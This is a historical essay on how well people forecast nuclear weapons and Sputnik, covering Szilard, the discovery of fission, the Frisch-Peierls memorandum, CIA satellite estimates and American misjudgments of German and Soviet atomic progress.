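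The company's research laboratories turned Szilard down that summer. He had limited himself to a more modest proposal, making artificial radioactive substances for medicine, because he could support it with published experiments. The laboratories estimated that it would take ten million million particles to produce one useful one. Szilard replied that they were wrong by a factor of at least ten million. They also rejected the idea as old, claiming that the Joliot-Curies had already produced radioactivity with neutrons. In October they admitted that this claim was false and apologised, but they did not change their decision.

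Szilard had no more success with physicists. He wanted about £2,000 to have somebody test each of the ninety-two elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, attributes the lack of support partly to his being relatively unknown in the field.

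In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian gives a better reason. The patent assumed a nuclear reaction that nobody in 1934 knew to exist, and no experiment supported it. Szilard imagined something like artificial radioactivity, in which a nucleus absorbs one neutron and releases one or two, and he mixed this with speculation about particles made of two or four neutrons. Wellerstein calls him half crank and half visionary, which seems fair. Szilard had correctly identified the sort of reaction needed, which nobody else had done, but his colleagues were right that he had no evidence for one.

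Eventually he lost faith too. On 21 December 1938, after disappointing experiments on indium, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same week, two chemists in Berlin were writing up the reaction he had been looking for.

### Why nobody saw fission before 1938

Physicists had been producing fission for more than four years by then without recognising it. In the spring of 1934 Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons, which was nearly the search Szilard had wanted to pay for. But they were looking for new radioactive substances and didn't check whether extra neutrons came out.

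When they reached uranium, they found several new kinds of radioactivity. They compared one of these chemically with the elements from lead to uranium, and it matched none of them. Since a nucleus that absorbs a neutron often ends up one place higher in the periodic table, they suggested they had made element 93.

The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out the gap in this reasoning in September 1934. Fermi had ruled out only the heavy elements. She wrote that a heavy nucleus struck by neutrons might break into several large pieces, which would be isotopes of known elements far from uranium. She was right, but she didn't mention energy or chain reactions. Her colleagues ignored the suggestion. She had neither tested it nor explained how a nucleus could break, and other scientists had failed to confirm her earlier claim to have found element 43.

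Their physical grounds seemed good. Every nuclear reaction then known chipped off something small, such as a proton or a helium nucleus. Theory explained why. A charged fragment has to get through an electrical barrier to leave the nucleus, and larger fragments are much less likely to do so. Wellerstein told Grace that physicists expected "a proton here or a neutron there", and that the complete rupture of a nucleus was a big mental jump from that.

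The chemistry also misled them. Chemists then placed uranium below tungsten in the periodic table, so they expected element 93 to resemble tungsten's neighbour, rhenium. Some fragments of a split uranium atom do behave this way, because they belong to the same columns further up the table, so the experimenters' results roughly matched their expectations.

They also had bad luck with equipment. In 1935 Fermi's colleague Edoardo Amaldi looked for energetic particles from bombarded uranium. He covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block its ordinary radiation, but the foil also blocked the fission fragments. Without it he would probably have seen enormous electrical pulses, too large to explain by a nucleus losing only a small piece.

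Today in Science History records that Arthur Dempster first detected uranium-235, the rare isotope responsible for most of the fissions, in 1935, two years after Rutherford's speech. A forecaster describing the Hiroshima bomb in 1933 would have had to name a material that no one knew existed.

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, uncovered the error. They thought that one of the products of bombarded uranium was radium, and they used barium, which is chemically similar, to carry it out of solution. They then tried to separate the two and could not. By the end of December 1938 they had concluded that the supposed radium was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn wrote to his former collaborator Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had fled to Sweden, and within days she and her nephew Otto Frisch had an explanation. A large nucleus behaves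 like a drop of liquid. When a neutron sets it in motion, it can stretch, form a waist and pull apart, so no large fragment has to break through the barrier whole.

Meitner calculated that the two pieces together would weigh less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, equivalent to 200 million electronvolts. Physicists could have made a similar calculation years earlier, because they had measured atomic masses accurately enough to see that medium-sized nuclei are more tightly bound than heavy ones. They hadn't thought it worth asking how much energy uranium would release if it split in two.

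If Fermi had followed up Noddack's suggestion, work on fission could have begun four years before the war. A forecaster in 1934 had no way to predict that delay.

### A remote possibility

When Szilard heard about fission from his friend Eugene Wigner in January 1939, he saw at once that it might be his missing reaction. Heavy nuclei contain a larger proportion of neutrons than medium-sized ones, so when uranium splits, the fragments have too many neutrons and should release some. Fermi, who had moved to New York, thought of this independently.

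The physicist Isidor Rabi told Szilard that Fermi had been discussing the idea at a meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Rabi to urge Fermi to keep it secret. As Szilard told the story, Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" The two then went to ask Fermi what he meant. He said there was a "remote possibility" that fission emitted neutrons and that somebody could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote possibility" meant, and Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

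Szilard recorded this on tape about twenty years later, and he had been on the other side of the argument, so the exact words may not be reliable. Fermi's 10% was for a chain reaction, not for a bomb within some number of years. He was already acting on that estimate, since he had set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. A single outcome can't show that 10% was a poor estimate given what he knew in January 1939. The phrase "remote possibility" was a worse failure than the number. Most listeners would take it to mean much less than 10%, and they would have been misinformed if Rabi hadn't asked for a number.

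Fermi and Szilard also disagreed about how to act under uncertainty. Szilard said that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. They could therefore have acted in opposite ways even if both had put the probability at 10%.

Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and combined it with beryllium to make slow neutrons. Any fast neutrons that appeared when these struck uranium had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw them in a single afternoon. Fermi's group detected them by a different method, and so did Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Joliot's team estimated an average of 3.5 neutrons per fission, against a modern value of about 2.5, as Wellerstein told Grace, and both figures are high enough to allow a chain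 reaction.

### From tons to kilograms

Most physicists still thought a bomb impractical, and their reasons were correct for natural uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238. Niels Bohr argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only the rare uranium-235. Fast neutrons can split uranium-238, but most of them lose too much speed in collisions first, and the uranium-238 then tends to absorb them.

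Mixing the uranium with water or graphite slows the neutrons and makes a chain reaction possible. Reactors work this way, but a bomb that did would be very poor, because slow neutrons take so long to get from one nucleus to the next that the material heats up, expands and stops reacting before releasing much energy. Separating out the uranium-235 would solve the problem, but Bohr thought this would take the industrial effort of a whole country.

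Estimates of the critical mass were discouraging as well. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin put it at about 40 tons for uranium oxide. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of a bomb that a boat might carry into a port but that might be too heavy for an aircraft. Three days later Winston Churchill, advised by the physicist Frederick Lindemann, wrote to the British air minister that there was no danger of a decisive new explosive for several years. He argued that the uranium would blow itself apart too early and might prove no more dangerous than existing explosives.

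In March 1940 Otto Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, worked out that with nearly all the uranium-238 removed, fast neutrons alone could sustain a chain reaction in uranium-235, and that the reaction would be over before the metal had time to fly apart. They were at the University of Birmingham, where their status as enemy aliens kept them off secret radar work. Using a formula Peierls already had for the critical mass, and their best guess at how readily a fast neutron splits uranium-235, they got about 600 grams, a ball just over four centimetres across.

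The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 52 kilograms, nearly ninety times what Frisch and Peierls estimated. A thick shell of heavy metal that reflects escaping neutrons lowers it to about 15 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had assumed that fast neutrons were about eight times as likely to cause fission as they are. This made their radius too small by a factor of four, which accounts for most of the error in the mass, because mass depends on the cube of the radius.

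Frisch and Peierls were right on the point that mattered to a strategist, that an aircraft could carry the bomb, because it can carry 52 kilograms of uranium-235 as well as it can carry one. But the British government might not have been so interested if they had given the true figure. Frisch later recalled estimating that about 100,000 separating tubes could produce a pound of uranium-235 within weeks. Producing ninety times as much would have seemed to require the industry of a whole country, as Bohr had thought. The tubes didn't work for uranium, and the Americans had to use other methods.

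The Frisch-Peierls memorandum, sent to the British government in 1940, was the most complete forecast of nuclear weapons that anyone had yet made. It described the material, a way to detonate it by bringing two pieces together quickly, and the force of the explosion, which Frisch and Peierls estimated at several thousand tons of dynamite for a five-kilogram bomb. It gave no date for when a bomb might be built. They expected radiation to kill people downwind, and thought that no shelter could protect against such a bomb and that the only effective response would be to threaten to use one in return. They also thought it conceivable that Germany was already building one. Their fear that Germany would be first proved mistaken, though they had little way of knowing that at the time.

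The committees that followed forecast dates. A British committee reported in 1941 that a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Wellerstein told Grace that it also judged the bomb too hard for Britain to build but perhaps not very hard for the United States, which did build it first. American officials had meanwhile concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs would take too much effort. The British finding changed the mind of Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Late in 1942 he forecast that production would start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945, at a cost of $400 million. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, and the project had cost $2 billion. Wellerstein thinks it was something of a coincidence that Bush's date was close, because the engineers didn't follow the plan he had based it on.

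### Who knew, and who was surprised

By early 1940 anyone with access to a physics library could learn that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction might be possible. The American physicist Louis Turner reviewed the subject that January and found about a hundred papers from a single year. Physicists in Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan had read them. The *New York Times* ran a front-page story about uranium-235 in May. Very few people knew that a few kilograms of it might be enough for a bomb, and physicists in Britain and the United States had begun to keep such results to themselves.

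The earlier papers were still available. In 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium-235 bomb, with enough correct detail that American security agents investigated him for a leak. He had used published sources and, unlike Wells, named the right material for the bomb.

Some people much closer to the project were more surprised than Cartmill's readers. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they had been making until it was announced on 6 August 1945. Harry Truman was first fully briefed in April, nearly two weeks after he became president. His chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, knew about the bomb but told him, as an expert in explosives, that it would never go off.

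Hahn heard about Hiroshima that evening at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge where the British were holding ten German scientists and secretly recording their conversations. Several of the scientists had spent the war on uranium research. When Hahn told the others, Werner Heisenberg, the most distinguished physicist among them, said he didn't believe a word of it.

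## Was Sputnik a surprise?

The Soviet Union announced more than two years in advance that it meant to launch a satellite, and American intelligence officers judged correctly that it could do so in 1957, though they didn't know the day. They also warned that whoever launched first would gain a great deal of prestige, but President Eisenhower gave this warning too little weight. By contrast, the United States had hidden its atomic bomb project from almost everyone, so Heisenberg could doubt the news from Hiroshima.

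### The warnings

In 1946, RAND's engineers wrote a satellite study in three weeks because General Curtis LeMay wanted the Army Air Forces to have one of their own before a meeting with the Navy. They estimated that the United States could launch a satellite in 1951. According to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*, top officials did not seriously consider the idea until 1955.

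They did so because of the International Geophysical Year, a research effort by nearly seventy countries that was to run from July 1957 to December 1958. In October 1954 the scientists planning it met in Rome and called for satellites. Americans and Russians both attended.

On 24 September 1954, Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, wrote to the agency's deputy director that it was "almost certainly feasible" to launch a small satellite within three years. Sputnik went up three years and ten days later. But Bissell was assessing only feasibility, and he thought the Americans and the Soviets were about equally capable of a launch.

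Both governments then made their plans public. In January 1955 Radio Moscow announced that a launch might come in the near future, and in April the Soviets named six leading scientists to a commission on space travel. At the end of July the president's press secretary announced plans for an American satellite (Hagerty 1955, *Statement by James C. Hagerty*). Shortly afterwards the Soviets declared that they would launch satellites during the Geophysical Year too.

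The CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs*, a National Intelligence Estimate of 20 December 1955, gave the first formal date for a Soviet satellite. The agencies judged that the Soviets could have a "relatively uninstrumented vehicle" by 1958 and a satellite able to collect and transmit scientific data by 1963. The second date was too late, since the Soviets orbited more than a ton of scientific instruments in May 1958. Ryan and Keeley, whose article is the main account of these warnings, quote the first forecast but omit the second.

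The CIA's scientific office soon moved its estimated launch date earlier. In January 1956 its analysts wrote that the Soviets could launch in late 1956 or early 1957 if they cared enough about being first and spared no cost or effort. In October, the CIA's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program (NSC 5520)* (1956) still listed early 1957 as possible. The next National Intelligence Estimate, in March 1957, used almost the same words but replaced "early 1957" with "1957".

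The forecast date had slipped, but nobody could call the earlier forecasts wrong, because they concerned what the Soviets were able to do. If no satellite appeared, the forecaster could always say that the Soviets had chosen to wait. This makes the forecasting record look somewhat better than it was.

However, in the CIA's March 1957 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, the agencies also judged that the Soviets would "probably make a major effort" to be first. Anyone who accepted both judgements and knew that the American satellite was not due until 1958 should have expected a Soviet launch within about a year. The CIA reviewers who complained in 1958 that nobody had predicted the launch were therefore a little unfair to their colleagues.

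The agencies had reached this view with very little evidence about the rocket. They argued that a country able to build long-range missiles had already solved most of the problems of launching a satellite, apart from giving it a small, long-lasting power supply. But nine days after issuing the estimate, officials admitted in *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* (1957) to an "almost total lack of firm evidence" on Soviet missiles of intermediate and intercontinental range. *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), written the same day, describes the firm evidence on Soviet missiles in general as still "extremely meager".

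Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's scientific office, told trainees in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right" about Sputnik without any really hard facts. Its analysts could make an educated guess because a satellite, unlike fission, required no new discovery about nature.

### No date

In April 1957 the CIA saw signs that the Soviets were preparing a launch, but its analysts couldn't tell whether it would be a satellite or an intercontinental missile, because the Soviets used the same rocket for both. In 1956 analysts had inferred from a Soviet delegate's remark about American radar that satellites would probably be launched from the missile site at Kapustin Yar, but the Soviets launched Sputnik from a newer site, Tyuratam. Allen Dulles had shown Eisenhower evidence of that site from the U-2 spy plane on 10 May 1957.

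By September the analysts knew more about the rocket. In *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests*, dated 18 September 1957, the agencies concluded that the Soviets had probably flown an intercontinental missile on 21 August and another on 7 September. Sputnik was launched less than a month after the September test.

The Soviets talked freely about their satellite, but their statements about its timing differed, and it was hard to tell beforehand which to believe. In April 1956 the CIA received a report that Leonid Sedov, whom it regarded as the programme's leading scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. The analysts couldn't decide whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. A report of July 1957 quoted another Soviet scientist as saying that the launch would come in September or October. On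 30 September the CIA reported that a third, at a conference in Washington, had said the satellite was still being tested. The launch came four days later, on the last day of the conference and within the period the second scientist had given.

Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, told an interviewer years later that by May 1957 her unit knew the Soviets would launch Sputnik between 20 September and 4 October. By her account, she urged Colonel Jack White, who headed a committee on scientific intelligence, to tell policymakers, but he refused because the information came from the Soviets. When Sputnik was launched, he lost a bet with her for a case of champagne.

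Page may have remembered the forecast as earlier than it was. Ryan and Keeley found no document from before July that gave September or October as the launch date, and she also misdated an anniversary she thought the Soviets might want to mark. But her unit did receive a letter of commendation for its reporting on Sputnik. Somebody in the CIA probably had a fairly good idea of the launch date by late summer and could not get a sceptical colleague to pass it on. Even so, a two-week window is close to tactical warning, and most of Washington never received it.

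The CIA has sometimes claimed more than its documents support. The web page for its Sputnik collection says that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. The office's June article had a confident title, "Soviet Preparations for Early Launching of an Earth Satellite", but the text was hedged. Dulles called the information on timing "very sketchy" in his letter of 5 July, in which he also declined to give a probability.

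Dulles gave a slightly different account after the launch. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), the senior officials who advise the president on defence and foreign policy, he told them on 10 October that the launch had been no surprise because the agencies had expected the Soviets to be capable of one any time after November 1957. That would mean Sputnik came earlier than expected. He or the note-taker had probably confused the date of an estimate with the date it forecast, since the written estimates from the previous autumn mention early 1957.

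Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) quotes Vince Houghton, a historian of intelligence at the International Spy Museum, as "somewhat skeptical" of the CIA's version. He has suggested that people can write documents of this kind to protect themselves. He is right to be wary, but the central claim holds because the estimates are now public, and their dates and wording match Ryan and Keeley's quotations.

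Soviet skill at long-range rocketry did surprise officials. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told the council on 10 October that it was greater than the Americans had believed. The satellite was so heavy that, as Eisenhower mentioned at the meeting, a Soviet academician had told an American scientist that somebody must have misplaced a decimal point. Nobody on the council seemed to doubt Dulles's figure of 165 to 185 pounds.

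It is less clear how far the warning had spread beyond the administration. Senator Russell told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members of Congress completely informed. But according to a CIA memo of January 1958, there was no record that anyone had told the committees about the satellite estimate, although someone might have mentioned it in an unrecorded session. Ordinary Americans could read the Soviet announcements but not the estimates, so they could not know that their government took the announcements seriously.

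### Why the United States was second

In 1955 the armed services proposed rival satellites. The Army wanted to use its Redstone missile, which already existed. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed Vanguard, which would carry better instruments on a rocket with two stages still under development. The administration chose Vanguard that autumn, although the Army's satellite could have been ready a year before Vanguard. Yanek Mieczkowski, a historian whom Ryan and Keeley quote, says the administration "rated science higher than speed".

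Eisenhower also wanted to keep the satellite separate from the missile programme. He thought using a missile might reveal military technology to the Soviets and would distract engineers from more important weapons. The Vanguard rocket was unclassified and looked peaceful. The separation was partly for show, because only military laboratories could build such a rocket, but it suited a satellite that the United States was offering to the world's scientists.

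Eisenhower had another reason, which he couldn't explain in public. Governments control the airspace above their territory, but nobody had settled how high this control reached. He wanted to establish "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country without permission. If a scientific satellite did so and nobody objected, it would be harder to object to a spy satellite later. The policy paper that the National Security Council approved in May 1955 covered both kinds of satellite. The historian Walter McDougall revealed this motive in 1985 using declassified council papers, and historians still disagree about how much it influenced the decision.

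Quarles told the National Security Council on 10 October 1957 that the Soviets had been "very helpful", since their satellite had flown over practically every nation and none had protested. This gave the United States a useful precedent for flying its own satellites over other countries. But it doesn't show that anyone in Washington wanted to come second, because an American launch would also have set that precedent.

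Karl Weber, who wrote a history of the CIA's scientific office, thought choosing Vanguard was a mistake. He believed the government could have achieved the same result sooner with existing military rockets, and that it never considered the satellite proposals as political warfare. Eisenhower more or less conceded the point about speed on 9 October, when he told reporters that merging the satellite project with military programmes could already have put an American satellite in orbit. He denied that an earlier launch would have justified the harm to science and missile development.

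The government had another opportunity to change course in the spring of 1957, when Vanguard was over budget. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 May, the estimated cost had risen from $15–20 million to $110 million. Eisenhower was annoyed that the scientists had started to "gold-plate" the instruments before anyone had shown that a satellite could reach orbit. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, complained that the project had "too many promoters and no bankers". Eisenhower decided to continue the project without making it more elaborate and to ask Congress for the money, and the minutes contain no proposal to speed it up.

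Eisenhower did care about national prestige. At the same meeting he insisted that it depended on getting a satellite into orbit, not on what the satellite carried. He seems to have thought the United States would earn this prestige whenever its own satellite flew, even if a Soviet one flew first.

### The effect that Eisenhower misjudged

Other officials had told him repeatedly that it would matter which country launched first. In a January 1955 letter to the defense secretary, quoted in VOA's *Declassified Documents Say US Knew Sputnik Was Soon to Orbit* (2017), Dulles predicted "incalculable international prestige" for the first nation to launch. In its policy paper that May, the council expected "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". Rockefeller's warning about a race the country must not lose came the same month. In April 1956 Scoville wrote that American scientific prestige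 would suffer serious damage if the Soviets were first.

These people were right, but Eisenhower had some reason to discount what the CIA said. The agency wanted an American satellite. CIA (1955), a memo from October, discusses how much the agency should contribute to the programme, and Scoville noted that the work would help in developing a reconnaissance satellite. Officials who want a project tend to overstate its importance to national prestige. "Incalculable" was also too vague to be a useful forecast. Eisenhower knew how a faster programme might affect his missiles, but nobody told him how many allies might waver or how much money Congress might demand if the Soviets won.

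Eisenhower was also judging Sputnik's military effect, and his judgment was largely right. The satellite only transmitted beeps and posed no threat. U-2 photographs had convinced him that the Soviets weren't far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so he could honestly tell reporters on 9 October that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled that Eisenhower had been worrying about Soviet missiles for years and cared about Sputnik mainly as evidence of their range. Houghton suggests in the Code and Dagger interview that Eisenhower's grasp of the bigger picture may have kept him from seeing the public relations problem.

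Politicians reacted immediately. Senator Stuart Symington called for a special session of Congress and a missile "czar". When Eisenhower promised that the American satellite would be more informative than Sputnik, Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, said it might have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers. Congressman William Minshall accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". The Soviets had already tested an atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than most officials expected, and people now began to talk of a "missile gap".

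The damage abroad was plain within a week. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told the council on 10 October that the first foreign reactions were "pretty somber". Allied governments were holding firm but wanted reassurance that the Soviets hadn't overtaken the United States, and neutral countries were congratulating themselves on their neutrality. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, was calmer. He thought diplomats at the United Nations were already getting over the surprise, because each side could still destroy the other.

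If Michael was right that the polls showed little trauma among ordinary Americans, then Eisenhower misjudged politicians, journalists and foreign governments more than he misjudged the public. That was still a serious error, because they were the ones who could make him change his policy.

Eisenhower could have prepared Americans for Sputnik by telling them in the summer of 1957 that a Soviet satellite was likely and harmless. The Soviets had already announced their plans, so this would have revealed no secrets. After the launch, he found it harder to convince the public because his best evidence came from secret U-2 flights. In November, Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he refused.

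Eisenhower had said in May 1957 that the lesson of the whole satellite programme was to avoid bragging before they had succeeded, but the government publicised its satellite in advance anyway. Soviet officials had said they would announce a launch only after it had succeeded. The Americans published the time of theirs, and when they had to postpone it early in December, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained to the National Security Council that the United States had become a laughing-stock. Two days after the postponement, the Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad.

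### What followed

At the council meeting on 10 October, Eisenhower told everyone to stand by the existing satellite programme. Arthur Larson, the director of the US Information Agency, wondered whether this was enough. He said he wasn't sure he believed his own argument, but that if the Soviets kept winning, the accumulated damage would be tremendous. He suggested planning to be first with a manned satellite or a trip to the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country couldn't set up a vast research programme in fields it knew nothing about and try to beat the Russians in all of them.

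Eisenhower had changed his position by January 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows him asking for Vanguard and the Army's satellite to join the missiles in the highest priority group. The National Security Council agreed on 22 January, fifteen weeks after he had told it to stick to the plan. According to Gleason, in *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting*, the council also gave top priority to any other satellite that the defense secretary judged to have key "political, scientific, psychological or military import". The Army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January, and Vanguard reached orbit in March.

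Congress created NASA that summer and soon afterwards voted large sums for scientific education. *Introduction to Outer Space*, a 1958 White House paper by Eisenhower's science advisers, listed national prestige among four reasons for a space programme. The National Security Council (1958) began its August policy paper on space by describing people's fascination with exploration.

These policies accepted the forecast that Eisenhower had discounted. The National Security Council's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting* records that in March 1959 the defense secretary recommended removing Vanguard from the list of top priorities and adding programmes including Mercury, a manned satellite of the kind Larson had suggested six days after Sputnik.

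## Why did governments misjudge how far their rivals had got?

After Sputnik, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within three or four years, but in 1961 it had about four. A decade earlier, they had underestimated Soviet progress. The CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would probably come in 1953, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. During the Second World War, Allied scientists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had decided not to build one.

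These forecasts should have been fairly easy, because each concerned a single known rival, and after Hiroshima nobody could doubt that a bomb was possible. The forecasters mainly had to judge how hard the rival was trying and how fast it could work. They overestimated how hard the Germans and the Soviet missile-builders were trying, and underestimated how fast the Soviet bomb-builders could work.

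### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was natural. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Heisenberg had stayed in Germany, and the German army had a uranium project, with the mines at Joachimsthal in occupied Czechoslovakia to supply it.

But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale effort. The physicists had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, which seemed too long to affect the war. A full-scale project would also have taken scarce materials and workers from other weapons. The scientists kept researching a reactor.

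The Germans were still trying to build a working reactor when the war ended. Henry Lowenhaupt, an American intelligence analyst who followed atomic research abroad from 1946, describes them in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* as only just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's group had achieved in Chicago in December 1942. They had designs for heavy-water plants and had tried several ways of separating uranium-235, but none had reached production. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. That can't be right if Lowenhaupt's description is accurate, because the Americans needed another two and a half years and an enormous industry to get from a working reactor to a bomb.

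In late 1944, Allied investigators learned from papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat heard at about the same time that there was no German programme to deter, and he became the only scientist to leave the American project for that reason.

### When would the Soviets have one?

Americans began forecasting when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb within weeks of Hiroshima, and Gordin has collected many of their forecasts. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and had access to all its secrets. Hans Bethe, who wrote his forecast with the physicist Frederick Seitz, had led the theorists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Arthur Compton had directed the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor. The table compares their forecasts, and those of the CIA and the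 British Joint Intelligence Committee, with the date of the first Soviet test.

| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb expected | How late the forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | In about ten years (1955) | 6 years |
| Groves | October 1945 | In 5 to 20 years (1950–65) | 1 to 16 years |
| Szilard | October 1945 | In about six years (1951) | 2 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy (1960–65) | 11 to 16 years |
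| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | In five years (1951) | About 2 years |
| CIA (its predecessor) | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months to 4 years |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 | More than 3 years |
| Compton | May 1948 | In at least four years (1952 or later) | Nearly 3 years or more |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 | Up to 16 months |
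| CIA | August 1949 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years |

The British date may seem more accurate than it was. Steury reports it as a date "by" which there would be a bomb. That could mean either the committee's best guess or the earliest date it thought possible.

Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb sooner than it did. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that the Soviets could perhaps do it in two years, but within six months he had changed his estimate to no more than five. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". When a lawyer read this out to him at a hearing in 1954, he said it had been a bad guess.

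Steury writes that the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate over time. In October 1946, its analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that projections ten years ahead were "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947, they doubted there would be a bomb before 1953 and were "almost certain" there would be none before 1951. By July 1948, they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The midpoint of the 1946 range was 28 months late, and the 1948 date was 46 months late.

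They had narrowed the range without learning much more. Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent President Truman the new dates in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). He admitted that it was still impossible to tell how far the Soviets had got, and that his analysts had to rely on what had happened in the United States, Britain and Canada. He also reported that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. A dictator disturbed by slow progress is likely to try to speed up the work, though Hillenkoetter's readers may have found the news reassuring.

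The memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible", but the test came ten months before that. A forecaster whose most likely date is wrong by four years may just have been unlucky. Leaving the actual date outside the possible range is a worse mistake, because readers will then make no plans for the event happening that early.

The CIA repeated its estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), it did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, writing that a Soviet bomb was probably four years away. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris on a flight from Japan to Alaska on 3 September, and government scientists were analysing it, but the CIA's estimators were out of touch with this work. Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September.

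The Air Force was better prepared for the first Soviet atomic test than its forecasts suggested. An inter-agency estimate it issued in July 1949 also gave mid-1953 as the most likely date, but by the spring of 1949 its aircraft were already making routine flights to look for debris.

### Calcium and ore

The CIA's analysts had some good evidence about Soviet progress. In December 1946 a chemical engineer told American officers in Berlin that the Bitterfeld works, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January the Americans knew that the Soviets required 30 tons a month and wanted it distilled to purify it. Lowenhaupt gives an insider's account in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

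Calcium can turn compounds of uranium into metal. Uranium fluoride contains four atoms of fluorine for each atom of uranium, and heated calcium pulls the fluorine away:

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Each uranium atom therefore needs two calcium atoms. An atom of uranium weighs 238 units and two atoms of calcium weigh 80, so 30 tons of calcium could in theory yield 30 × 238/80, or about 89 tons of uranium. The yield is lower in practice because a factory uses more calcium than the reaction needs and loses some of the metal. The analysts estimated it at about 60 tons a month.

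So much calcium had no obvious use outside atomic energy. American firms made only three to five tons a year for other purposes. Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month for radio valves during the war, but that calcium was only 95% pure. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron. Reactor fuel needs such a strict limit because boron absorbs neutrons and can stop a chain reaction, but railway bearings and radio valves don't. In July 1947 a source with access to Bitterfeld's records supplied a shipping document for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German uranium specialists were known to be working.

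So much uranium metal suggested reactors for making plutonium. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the Soviets appeared to be building two, with a total power of 500 megawatts. In 1949 they estimated that reactors of this size would use about 500 tons of uranium a year and produce 200 to 400 grams of plutonium from each ton, or 100 to 200 kilograms a year in total. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so this would have been enough for at least sixteen such bombs a year.

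But the analysts also estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground. At 60 tons a month, this would have run out in less than four years. The analysts wrote that the estimated reserves could not support a project of this size and that the programme was not going well, when they could have concluded that the Soviets had found more uranium.

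In fact the Soviets were already using low-grade ore from the Urals. The CIA's figures came largely from geological surveys made before the war, when hardly anyone wanted uranium and few people looked for it. The analysts had no direct evidence of the new mines, but they knew that a former director of the Joachimsthal mines was prospecting in Central Asia.

Their trust in the surveys is understandable. Most of them were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, and Steury suggests that they were used to hard scientific data and less comfortable with reports from spies. Lowenhaupt, who was one of them, blames "hubris". Nobody considered that the Soviets might be planning with full engineering information and that the American ore figures might be too low. His account is more believable because he is criticising his own office. Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence,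 made a similar complaint a month after the test, saying that the ore estimates rested entirely on geological reasoning.

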